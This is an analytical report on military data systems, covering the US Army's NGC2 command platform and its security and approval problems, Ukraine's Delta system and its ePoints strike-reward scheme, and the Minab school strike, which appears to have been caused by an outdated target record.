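Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, did not dispute the findings. In early October 2025 he told Reuters that developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks, and that probably only one application still had vulnerabilities. dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*, a second-hand account, adds that the fixes allowed an exercise on 15 September to go ahead on time. The Army could have restricted accounts or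 removed a dangerous application in ten days, but that is a short time to examine more than 600 possible flaws, and Garciga did not say that it had done so by 15 September.

The headline of Collins (2025), *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, goes further than Garciga did. The statement Collins quotes refers to "triaging" vulnerabilities and putting "mitigations in place". A mitigation makes a flaw less dangerous but may leave it in the software. *Accelerating Transformation* (Marino, 2026), an Army article about a conference the previous October, still lists software security and control of access to data among the problems people were working on.

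By July 2026 the Army had described its application checks in more detail. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports Welch's statement that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. During recent testing, monitoring software detected odd behaviour in one application and automatically cut it off while investigators looked for signs of an attack. This is good evidence that the Army can isolate an application, but it doesn't establish that the Army can tell which soldier opened or changed a record.

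| Fault in September 2025 | Public evidence of a fix | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Users could reach all data and applications | General statements by the Army and Anduril | Who can now read or change which data |
| No log of users' actions | The same general statements | What the system records and how long it keeps it |
| Applications without an Army security assessment | Garciga's account of quick repairs, and Welch's description of the later checks | The results of the checks |

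The Army may well have fixed all three faults. It has good reasons not to publish the weaknesses of a system that soldiers are using, but it could say that an independent team had repeated Chiulli's assessment and give the new rating. It does not appear to have done so. Chiulli's memo was an example of the process working, since an official with the authority to object found the faults before a whole division depended on the software.

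Soldiers also have to be able to use the controls. Major General Ellis of the 4th Infantry Division told reporters that troops using an early version had to type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors change it so that soldiers log in once and further security checks run in the background. This probably improved security too, because people who find a password too difficult to enter tend to leave the tablet unlocked or share an account.

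### From one battalion to a division

NGC2 had its first proof of principle in March 2025, with a battalion and its higher headquarters at Fort Irwin in California. The 4th Infantry Division then tested larger versions in a series of exercises called Ivy Sting. At one of them, crews using the new artillery software fired 26 live howitzer missions alongside crews using the old system. The programme needs direct comparisons like this, but the account Stone quotes comes from Anduril's website. It contrasts a team "struggling with delays" with one that fired "in seconds", and the quoted passage gives no exact times and no comparison of accuracy.

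The Washington Times (2025) reported that the division achieved 11 of 13 critical objectives at the third Ivy Sting. Ellis explained that one piece of software was not quite ready but had not been due until January. The score therefore partly measures whether development was on schedule, which does not guarantee that the system sends guns the correct coordinates.

In May 2026, the 4th Division used NGC2 across two large training areas in Colorado while testers simulated cyber and electronic attacks. That month, the 25th Division linked sensors, artillery and airspace management between Hawaii, the mainland United States and the Philippines. These were much harder tests of the connections. But the Army didn't announce the common baseline until June, so the 25th Division had tested a data layer that the Army was about to change.

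The last prototype trial was Project Convergence-Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin in July. It lasted 10 days and involved some 10,000 participants and 90 technologies, according to Terrill (2026), in *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*. The 4th Division faced an opposing force in the desert and planned to use NGC2 as its only command-and-control system. Axios reports that connection problems temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of the platform. Others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. Army leaders also admitted that some hardware struggled in the heat, according to Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*.

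The whiteboards gave those soldiers a record that did not depend on the network. They would have been even more useful if somebody had regularly compared them with the tablets and counted the differences.

After the trial, the Army said that NGC2 shortens the "digital kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and lets soldiers deal with more targets in less time, but it gave no figures to support this. The published numbers describe the size of the exercise, not how well the data layer worked. More useful measures would include how often a target's recorded position was altered between sensor and gun, how old supply figures were when planners used them, and how long separate copies of the data took to match after a lost connection was restored. The Army may have collected all of these without releasing them.

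Ellis called NGC2 "functional but not optimized" and said the division would spend the next year working out how best to fight with it. He thereby conceded that the staff's methods lagged behind the software, and that a unit receiving it in late 2026 would have to help finish the work. He also told Axios that the system was "ready but not done" and would never be done. That attitude is normal among software developers, but it means testers will never have a final version to test.

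### Outside scrutiny and the rollout

Major Christopher Nelson of the Army's test command described a more basic difficulty at a conference covered by AFCEA's *Army Seeks Solutions for Evaluating New Technologies*. He said the Army had never before had to evaluate artificial intelligence or a data mesh, the kind of network of linked data stores on which NGC2 depends. Army Cyber Command assessed NGC2's defences during the trials and passed its findings to the developers. This was a valuable check from outside the programme, though not from outside the Army, and the findings do not appear to be public.

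Congress and its auditors have mostly asked about money and planning. The final version of the 2026 defence authorisation bill held back half of NGC2's funds until the Army provided more information, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*. In August 2026, the Government Accountability Office's *Army Modernization* called for better schedule and cost information to support the expansion. These are proper questions for auditors, but the answers would not show whether the programme has good access controls.

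The Army has begun expanding NGC2 anyway. III Armored Corps in Texas started receiving equipment in September 2026, but only for the transport and infrastructure layers. These let it exchange data faster and run new software later, but it does not yet have NGC2's shared data or applications. I Corps, which covers the Pacific, is to get all four layers, with the first software due in October. *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the I Corps commander wants NGC2 across the corps by the end of the 2027 fiscal year but said this depends on money. On 30 September the Army awarded Anduril $162.8 million to keep developing the baseline, under a contract worth up to $1.8 billion. Two weeks later it announced awards totalling $93.6 million to nine companies for applications that will run on the baseline.

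### Sixty companies and one approval

More than 60 companies contribute to NGC2, and the Army intends to keep adding and dropping them. At Fort Irwin the platform had over 40 applications. If each application changed once a month, the platform would change about twice every working day.

The Pentagon's usual form of approval suits software that does not change. According to *Outpaced*, a CSET study (Carroll, 2026), a system needs an authorisation to operate, which covers a particular combination of people, procedures and technology used for a particular mission and can last up to three years. Developers must document any "significant" change and may have to submit it for another review, but the rules do not define that word precisely. A programme manager with an urgent update can call it minor and release it, or wait months for an answer.

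Delaying software fixes can also be dangerous. A former intelligence officer told Carroll they firmly believed that faulty software had caused civilian deaths while repairs awaited approval. This is one person's judgement about an unnamed case, but the problem is real. If the Belgrade databases had been modern software, nobody would have wanted a correction to the embassy's address to wait months for approval.

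Carroll also describes a mismatch of incentives, in which authorising officials answer for security breaches but not for delays, while programme managers answer for delivering on time. The Army has tried to speed up authorisation by cutting the number of network-level authorisers to about seven and giving commanders more authority over their own systems, as Garciga explained in Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026). Having fewer authorisers should make decisions more consistent, but a commander who approves a new supply application for one brigade may have no way of knowing that a targeting tool elsewhere will use its figures.

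The Army scans NGC2 software when it arrives and keeps scanning it in use. Ellis said that taking the whole system apart for a security check at the end "would take forever". The Army has also sought a "continuous authority to operate" for the Palantir cloud service on which NGC2 relies. Under this type of approval, officials assess how a supplier builds, checks and monitors its software instead of approving each new version. It is hard to see a realistic alternative for a system that changes twice a day, but the approach depends on good monitoring, which Carroll finds military programmes have rarely achieved since it became a formal requirement in 2014.

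Shared platforms also save work. Carroll writes that an application built for an approved platform can inherit more than 80 per cent of its required security controls, such as identity checks and logging. This is more efficient than asking 60 companies each to develop their own. But if the platform's logging is faulty, every application that relies on it may have the same gap.

Security scans look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. They are not designed to detect that a supplier has started recording ammunition in pallets instead of single shells. Such an update could pass every scan, and the supply application might work perfectly, but a targeting tool that still treated the figures as single shells could show a full battery as almost empty.

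Disconnected units make the testing problem worse, because they may miss updates. If 40 applications could each be in either an old or a new version, there would be more than a trillion possible combinations. Only a tiny fraction would ever occur, but which ones did would depend partly on which units had lost their satellite links. Welch also wants soldiers to be able to adjust AI models in the field, according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. Two brigades could then run the same version of an application and get different outputs. As with Maven, test results would soon go out of date, and investigators would need a record of each unit's model.

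The Army could schedule updates according to what they affect. A patch that closes a security hole without changing shared data could go out within hours. A change to the meaning of a shared field, such as the switch from shells to pallets, should wait until engineers have used the registry to find every application that reads the field and have tested those applications together. Some urgent updates will both close a security hole and change a shared field, and a commander may then have to choose between leaving the hole open and relying on an ammunition count that nobody has checked.

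## Ukraine's Delta system and drones bought with strike points

The US Army has only begun to field NGC2, but since August 2024 Ukraine has linked targeting to supply while fighting a full-scale war. Ukrainian units film their drone strikes and upload the videos to a battlefield system called Delta. When analysts confirm a hit, the unit earns "ePoints", which it can spend on drones and other equipment in the government's online store, Brave1 Market. The scheme is officially called Army of Drones Bonus.

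Delta combines drone video, satellite images, sensor data and reports from the front into one picture of the battlefield. Averre (2026) reports in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* that a group called Aerorozvidka first developed it in 2015, and that the armed forces had introduced it at every level by August 2025. The government launched Brave1, the programme that runs the store, in 2023 to bring soldiers and arms makers together.

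Officials designed the scheme as a feedback loop in which units use the equipment they buy with points to make the strikes that earn more points. Mykhailo Fedorov, who launched it as digital minister and later became defence minister, called it "kind of a self-reinforcing cycle" in The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025).

### From detection to the next strike

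| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Crews and software search live drone video | People and AI |
| Decision | A person chooses to strike, sometimes on software's recommendation | People, with some AI advice |
| Strike | A pilot steers the drone, and on some drones software guides the last moments | People and some AI |
| Upload | The unit sends its videos to Delta | People |
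| Verification | Analysts in Kyiv check the footage and class the target as hit or destroyed | People |
| Points | The unit's account grows by the value set for that target | Officials set the values |
| Order | The unit logs in through Delta and chooses equipment | People |
| Delivery | The Defence Procurement Agency signs a contract with the manufacturer and arranges delivery | People, using an ordering system called DOT-Chain Defence |

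Most of the AI is at the start of the loop, where it detects targets. Delta's detection software, Avengers, processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 per cent of targets in real time, according to ministry figures that the defence publisher Janes reported in August 2026. The figures do not include how often the software marks something that is not a target. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes using AI guidance have increased tenfold in 2026, and that a human still decides whether to strike.

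Reconnaissance crews can earn points by marking a target's position on the map for another unit's drone to hit. Fedorov compared this to ordering an Uber.

A claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). Usually one comes from the attacking drone, whose picture cuts out on impact, and the other from a second drone watching from a distance. In October 2026 Ukraine recorded 257,264 drone hits, about 8,300 a day. At five minutes per hit, checking them all would take about 86 analysts working eight hours every day. Officials have not published how many analysts there are or how long they spend.

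Delivery used to be the slowest step. In June 2025 a company commander said her unit had been waiting since January for drones it had earned (Shevko, *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, 2025). That August officials connected Delta, the store and the ordering system, and *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, 2025) gave an average delivery time of 10 days. By November 2026 items in stock took about eight days (Mukhina, *What do front-line units pick most...?*, 2026). Faster delivery helps crews who lose drones every day. It also ties supply more closely to strike claims, so a false claim can bring a unit real drones within days, before anyone has had much time to question it.

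Specialists also label the footage to train target-recognition software. Averre reports an archive of about five million labelled images, most of them from Delta. Crews have a reason to film whatever earns points, so the archive probably contains many images of tanks and infantry and fewer of things the software should learn not to target.

### How far the scheme has spread

The Guardian reported that the number of drone units taking part rose from 95 in August 2025 to 400 that autumn. Shevko had already counted more than 420 before the August redesign, so much of the rise probably came from units moving to the new version. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment* (2026) that nearly 95 per cent of units that operate drones had joined by April 2026.

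President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025 (President of Ukraine, *Today, More Than 80% of Enemy Targets Are Destroyed by Drones*, 2026). The defence ministry's count for 2026 had passed two million by 19 November. UNN's *Amazon for war* reported that units ordered 148,000 items with points in 2025. By November 2026, the store had delivered more than 774,000 items in total.

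A hit means only that the drone struck its target, which may have survived. The scheme also rewards units for recording hits, so some of the growth may come from crews filming strikes they would not have recorded before.

### How officials change the points

The table combines values from the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, the Guardian, UNN's *Ministry of Defense doubles "bonuses" for destroying enemy drone operators* and Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*.

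| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Tank damaged or immobilised | 20 |
| Soldier killed or seriously wounded | 2 at first, 6 by mid-2025, 12 from September 2025 |
| Drone operator killed | 25 in autumn 2025, twice the infantry value in April 2026 |
| Soldier captured | 120 in autumn 2025, ten times the value of a kill |

Published accounts of the point values do not fully agree. Shevko already put infantry at 12 points in June 2025, and quoted an officer, Oleksandr Karpiuk, who complained that killing a skilled drone operator earned only 3.2. The ministry announced the doubled reward for operators as new in April 2026, although 25 points for an operator was already about twice the 12 for infantry. The Washington Post reports that the values are now classified, so outsiders cannot tell what changed.

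The first big change to the points system raised the value of strikes on infantry. Strikes on vehicles had earned far more points than strikes on soldiers, so some crews chased armoured vehicles and ignored infantry who were getting dangerously close. Senior commanders argued about this at their monthly briefings, one of which led to the increase. Russian forces then pulled their vehicles back from the front and relied more on small groups of soldiers, and officials doubled the infantry value again.

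Fedorov told the BBC that his team could see motivation change when the point values did. The casualty figures are limited evidence that higher rewards increased Russian losses. Ukraine recorded 18,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024, and the Guardian attributed this partly to the doubled reward. But the reward doubled only that September, and over the eleven months between the two figures the scheme also grew and Russia sent more men forward on foot. Monthly casualties later reached about 35,000, though Russian losses also tend to rise in autumn and winter, when there is less cover.

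Strikes on soldiers now seem to account for a large share of the points. In March 2026 drones killed or seriously wounded over 35,300 soldiers and hit more than 151,200 targets in all. At 12 points per soldier, those casualties were worth about 424,000 points. Petrov reports that Brave1 awarded 914,101 points in May. If the two months were similar, soldiers made up about a quarter of the targets but accounted for nearly half the points.

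Ryan O'Leary, an American who had commanded a company in Ukraine's army, argued in early 2026 that this was the wrong emphasis. He said ePoints had given units a false incentive to hunt infantry at the front, while Russian drones attacked supply vehicles and drone crews far behind Ukrainian lines. Gusiev reports two replies in *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*. Karpiuk largely agreed with O'Leary but pointed out that Russian jamming stopped most Ukrainian attack drones from reaching the rear. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that army corps commanders kept asking for strikes on infantry. His units hit targets at an average depth of only 1.44 kilometres, and 39 per cent of those targets were infantry, compared with a planned 30 per cent.

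All three explanations may be partly right. Separating the effect of the points from the other two explanations would require knowing what crews would have attacked without a reward. In January 2026 Zelenskyy called 50,000 Russian losses a month the "optimal level", but he also said that losses could not be the only objective of drone work and asked for more attacks on supply lines and drone operators.

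The ministry then planned to make points depend on the range of a hit. Business Insider's *Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the scheme was encouraging attacks on barracks and on trucks more than 100 kilometres from the front. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyses lessons for a drone regiment, said it was "absolutely" changing which targets soldiers pursued. New types of drones were also making deeper attacks possible, so the points were again only one cause of the change.

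Changing how many points a target is worth can redirect hundreds of units without anyone ordering a particular strike. An order comes from a known officer, and a subordinate can object that it makes no sense in that sector, whereas point values apply everywhere at once. Commanders can still overrule them. Yuriy Fedorenko, who leads the Achilles drone regiment, told the Guardian that his crews sometimes had orders to destroy targets worth few points. Another commander said that competition stops as soon as the Russians launch an offensive. Both lead drone units that compete for points, so they have some reason to defend the scheme, but their accounts are plausible.

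### Do successful units pull ahead?

A pilot named Denys compared the scheme to football's Premier League, telling Shevko that a unit without the right equipment at the start would never catch up. Brave1's figures show that in May 2026 two of the more than 400 participating units, one from the security service and one from the drone forces, earned 18 per cent of all points.

Whether a unit keeps an early lead in drones depends on how many new drones it earns for each one it uses. Suppose two equally skilled units each get 100 drones a month from central supply, use all their drones each month, and earn enough points, on average, for one new drone for every five used. If one starts with 300 drones and the other with 100, they have 160 and 120 the next month, then 132 and 124, and both eventually settle at 125. A fifth of their drones then come from points, which matches Shevko's report that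 the scheme supplied only 20 per cent of the drones in many units. If the units earned more than one new drone for each one used, the gap would grow every month.

A difference in scoring does last. A unit that earned back half a drone for each one used would settle at 200. The reason might be better pilots, but it might also be a busier sector or having the second drone needed to film its hits. A unit that cannot film its hits earns nothing, however well it fights. The New York Times' *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (2025) reports that some infantry units created drone teams to earn equipment too.

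The defence ministry responds that points supplement central supply, which units receive regardless of their score. This protects weaker units only while central supply remains large enough. In October 2026, one in five drones that the procurement agency bought came through DOT-Chain (Mukhina, 2026, *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine’s online arms store for front-line units didn’t exist*). A software developer who spoke to Shevko worried about units in quiet sectors, which earn few points one month and may be attacked the next.

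The results also influence what the state buys centrally. *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes the scheme as a source of "objective data" on how products perform. The data are useful, but a drone bought mainly by the best crews will look better than it is.

### Disputed credit and false claims

Several weapons often hit the same target, so units argue over who destroyed it. A soldier told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some attacked disabled vehicles again for extra points. A second strike is sometimes sensible, because the enemy can recover and repair a damaged tank, but units earn points for it either way. Shevko reports that some units kept intelligence from their neighbours. Fedorenko blamed a minority of selfish commanders and described two units that had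 each insisted the other take credit for a vehicle. Awarding points to reconnaissance crews for targets that others strike should encourage them to share intelligence.

One brigade's false entries affected the national ranking. *Destruction rating* (Butusov, 2025) investigates the brigade, which claimed the most destroyed targets in its area in December 2024. Its entries counted one dead soldier several times, recorded two four-man assault groups as killed when the video showed otherwise, and listed an undamaged armoured vehicle as destroyed. Butusov described these as errors caused by weak checks. Oversight in Kyiv had also weakened that month because it was unclear who was in charge of the verification team.

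Neighbouring units raised the alarm because they knew what had happened in their area and could see the ranking. After a review, the brigade lost 300 points, and officials let adjacent units cross-check strike reports. Those units make good checkers because they don't rely on the claimant's video for their knowledge, though as rivals they also gain when a claim fails.

Brovdi said in dev.ua's *There are units in which out of 100 targets submitted* that checkers had rejected 40 per cent of some units' claims in April 2026, and that a new audit team now examined material at command posts before submission. The rejections show that the checks stop many bad claims, but not how many get through. The subject also attracts propaganda. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* debunks a video about a supposed market in faked strike footage.

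### What the strike record leaves out

Brovdi says that Delta holds each strike's coordinates, time and crew number, and there is video from two angles. This is a better record for technical attribution than investigators had for the Patriot shootdowns. Two US Army lawyers, Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that such footage lets a reviewer see what the crew saw and may deter unlawful attacks.

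They also note that a unit might not submit a questionable strike, and that crews chasing points might attack on incomplete intelligence. Brovdi estimates that about 20 per cent of hits go unconfirmed, for example when soldiers die inside a collapsed building. Misses earn nothing, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the confirmed strikes alone.

The video can show that a drone hit a truck, but not why the crew chose it. The crew may have been following an order, a pin from a reconnaissance unit or a software recommendation, or may have needed more points. The published descriptions of the record mention none of these. If Avengers had labelled a farm lorry as a rocket launcher, an investigator would need the label, the software version and the footage from before the attack. A crew that recognised its mistake afterwards would have no reason to upload anything.

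Ukraine could fill part of this gap by having Delta automatically keep the video of every armed flight, including misses, together with the source of the target and the point values in force that day. Crews could then not choose which strikes to record. But the archive would be valuable to Russian intelligence, and crews working over jammed links could not always supply video.

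## The Minab school strike of February 2026 and its target data

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children, in the deadliest reported strike of the war. There is little public evidence of why the building was chosen as a target, but officials have told reporters that American databases still listed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), although it had been a separate school for about ten years.

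The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. Nearly all the information about the cause comes from unnamed officials, so it is less reliable than the satellite images and videos of the school.

### What is certain, and what governments have said

Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, places the school less than 100 yards from an IRGC naval base. The school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. By 2017, Google Earth showed an outdoor play area. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* counts at least six precise strikes inside the base on the morning of the school strike, which makes a stray missile unlikely. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building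 was the intended point of impact.

The US government has never formally accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain, and later said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to KTNV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*. In late June he said, "I don't think it was us," according to Julia Frankel's Associated Press article *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). His doubt is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Iran blamed the United States and Israel from the first day. Israel's military said it knew of no Israeli operation in the area.

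Reported death tolls vary. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) gives the figures from Iranian state media. Kalinin's *Провал разведки и технологий* ("A failure of intelligence and technology", 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September.

| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, quoted by CNN | 182 | 168 |
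| UN and Iranian officials, quoted by Livingstone | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| Bloomberg, summarised by Kalinin | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Iran's final official toll | 156 | 120 pupils |

The number 168 appears both as a total and as the number of children, so somebody may have copied it without its label. The last two rows are probably the most reliable, because early counts changed as officials identified more of the bodies. Their counts differ by three children, the same as the number of missing pupils whose remains searchers never found. The number of missiles was still unclear when Frankel wrote in July. Bloomberg later reported that two Tomahawks had hit the school and the ground beside it.

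### An inquiry without a published report

Within a week of the strike, military staff had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the routine study of what a strike hit. CNN's sources said the results indicated that the United States was responsible. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had reached the same preliminary finding and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation. According to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026), officials expected it to take months and to include interviews with those who planned, commanded and carried out the strike.

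The investigators, who came from outside Central Command, submitted their findings to it in April. In May Cooper said the Pentagon was "coming to an end" of its inquiry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). By July lawmakers were demanding the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials meant to withhold them until after the midterm elections, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). The elections took place on 3 November, and Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still released nothing as of 26 November.

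A US official told CNN that the delay after April was due to the need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. This is plausible, since the record was already wrong in 2016, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not at least confirm whose missile it was.

The Pentagon also skipped the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The official said the independent investigation replaced that stage, while one of CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead together. Using independent investigators made some sense, because the DIA maintains the target database and would have been reviewing its own record. But Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from their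 interviews, while other officers who were still choosing targets in Iran urgently needed to know how an old record had got through the targeting process.

The Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), spoke to more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel. The news organisations that covered the strike had their own sources, but several of those sources described the same preliminary findings. Their agreement is therefore good evidence of what the investigators concluded in March, but weaker evidence that the investigators were right.

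### How an old record outlived its correction

The DIA gives each potential target in its database a "basic encyclopedia" number. Military Times cites CNN's sources as saying that Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from DIA intelligence that did not show the school. The table's middle column comes mainly from satellite images, and its last column comes from unnamed officials.

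| Date | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| Before the wall | Building inside the IRGC base | IRGC facility |
| 2013–2016 | A wall separates the building from the base | No change |
| 2017 | Play area visible from above | No change |
| 2019 | School in use | An analyst notes the changes in a separate tool |
| Shortly before the war | School in use | Messages warn that intelligence on targets is old |
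| 28 February 2026 | Pupils and teachers inside | The old record supplies the coordinates |

The analyst's note in 2019 was the best chance to prevent the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the analyst recorded the changes in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Kalinin adds that nobody entered the information in the database. Both accounts appear to rely on the same Bloomberg reporting, so they count as one piece of evidence, though the satellite images confirm that there were changes to notice.

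Planners can often use a target record as soon as they need it, because many applications read from the database. Far fewer people can change a record. If any analyst could reclassify a site, a careless one could label a school as a base, and so could an intruder with a stolen password. But this restriction means a correction has to wait until someone with the right permission hears of it, checks it and enters it. Meanwhile, the old record remains available to everyone. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how Maven condenses hours or days of strike planning into minutes of clicking and dragging. The analyst's note was at least six years old on the day of the strike and had still not reached the database.

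A late correction to the database may not be enough, because planners may already have copied the record into a target list, worked out coordinates from it and loaded those into a missile. Each copy then needs its own correction, and somebody has to know where the copies are. News of a mistaken strike can also arrive too late, though Forensic Architecture, a research group at the University of London, argued in July that Iranian media reports of the first strike gave US forces a chance to recognise their mistake before they struck the area again.

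Doubts about a target could reach planners faster than corrections if flagging a record were separate from changing it. If the analyst had been able to attach a note to the site's encyclopedia number, every application that used the number could have shown the word "disputed" beside the target, and the DIA would still have decided whether to change the record. An intruder could also abuse this by marking real targets as disputed, but that would delay planners rather than cause a strike on a school.

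### The warnings that commanders bypassed

Some warnings reached people who could have stopped the strike. CNN reported on 7 July that senior officers had received messages warning that the intelligence behind the list of Iranian targets was badly out of date. Three sources told CNN about the messages, according to Common Dreams. In a later CNN story, which Egypt Independent republished, two of them said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

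The people approving targets knew from these messages that their information was old, but the messages were less useful than the analyst's note. An old record is often still correct, since air bases and bunkers seldom move. If hundreds of targets carried the same warning, commanders had no reason to worry about the one in Minab in particular. Someone else had known for years what had changed at that site, but the note explaining it was in the wrong tool.

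The commanders could have had the old records checked. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare an old satellite image of a site with a recent one, 50 analysts could check a thousand sites in ten hours. That would be a heavy load for one headquarters but a small one for American intelligence as a whole, and commanders could have started with buildings in or near towns. Some sites would take longer, and a school does not always look like one from above, but this one had a play area and its own entrances from the street.

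Semafor's military experts said it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. They thought that without one, reviewers using the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military.

### Weighing the causes

All the press accounts blame old intelligence, and without it nobody would have aimed at the school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a statement issued the day after The New York Times reported the preliminary findings, said that using old intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions. Databases of this size will always contain old records, so it is harder to explain why nobody caught this one than why it was there.

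Cuts to civilian protection are one possible reason. According to Kalinin's summary of Bloomberg, the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm lost about 90 per cent of their staff, Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from that team checked the Minab site before the strike. TribLIVE reported that Captain Tim Hawkins, Central Command's spokesman, denied that only one person had the job but gave no other number.

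The cuts cannot explain the error in the record, which was made years earlier. Even the original ten people would have had about 100 targets each on the first day. The loss of their work on the no-strike lists may have mattered more. TribLIVE, quoting a man who used to work at the Pentagon, reports that efforts to update the lists stopped after the cuts. Software can compare a target list with a no-strike list in seconds, however many targets there are, so one correct entry for the school might have done more good than nine extra reviewers. The man also said that people in the Pentagon had long known the list was out of date. The cuts therefore worsened an existing weakness, which the Belgrade bombing had exposed 27 years before.

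The pace of the strikes is a good explanation for ignoring the warnings. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that Trump had asked for an overwhelming opening attack only days beforehand, which left less time to compile the target list. Pace does not explain the old record well, since the DIA had about ten years to update it. The United States also partly chose the pace, because it decided when the war would start. It could have delayed strikes on any fixed site with a warning until someone had checked a recent image, since a site such as a naval base would not move in the meantime.

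The remaining possible cause is reliance on AI. Some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence by itself, according to Kalinin's summary. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn of this danger. The expectation is understandable, since Maven drew on more than 150 sources. But it is not public how many people held it, or whether any of them handled the Minab target. It is also unclear whether the tool with the analyst's note was one of those sources.

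Old data and the bypassed warnings are therefore the best-supported explanations for the strike. There is less evidence that staff cuts and misplaced trust in Maven removed a check that would have worked, though both are plausible.

### Would the strike have happened without Maven?

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot apparently had no decisive role in choosing the school. These accounts do not necessarily conflict, because a language model could have contributed to the campaign's target list without being the reason this building was on it.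 The Minab site was already in the database, so AI was not needed to find it.

The old record would have existed without Maven, and Semafor's sources blamed the people responsible for that record. Planners using older software could have taken the same coordinates from the same database. More people would have handled the target, but as in Belgrade, that would have helped only if one of them had looked at other evidence. In March the Pentagon was asked whether a human had verified the target. Such a check would have done little to catch the error unless that person used a recent image.

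Maven may have made more difference to the number of targets. If CSIS's tenfold estimate is right, planners without Maven could have included only about 100 targets on the first day and might have left out a minor base. Forensic Architecture thought the base's work was probably administrative, and Minab's mayor said the military had left about 15 years earlier. But a naval site close to the Strait of Hormuz might have ranked high on any list, particularly if the database exaggerated its importance.

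Iranian authorities ordered schools to close on the first day of the war, and teachers in Minab were already telephoning parents to collect their pupils when the missile hit. If slower planning had put the site on the second day's target list, the same mistake would probably have destroyed an empty building. This is the best argument that Maven's speed contributed to the children's deaths, and it would hold even if the software worked perfectly. But it depends on Maven having put the school on the first day's list, which nobody outside the investigation can confirm. Lawfare makes the general point that AI can magnify old sources of error by increasing the speed and scale of attacks.

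Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software caused the strike. The last claim is correct on the public evidence. If a database lists a school as a base, a program that displays it as a base has not malfunctioned. But the public evidence is thin because the Pentagon has not released its findings, which might cover matters for which Palantir would have to answer. These include whether Maven showed planners the age of the record, and whether it displayed the warnings that CNN describes or dropped them when it imported the data. A planner who saw only a marker and a weapon recommendation would have had less reason to doubt the target than one who saw a note that the intelligence was years old.

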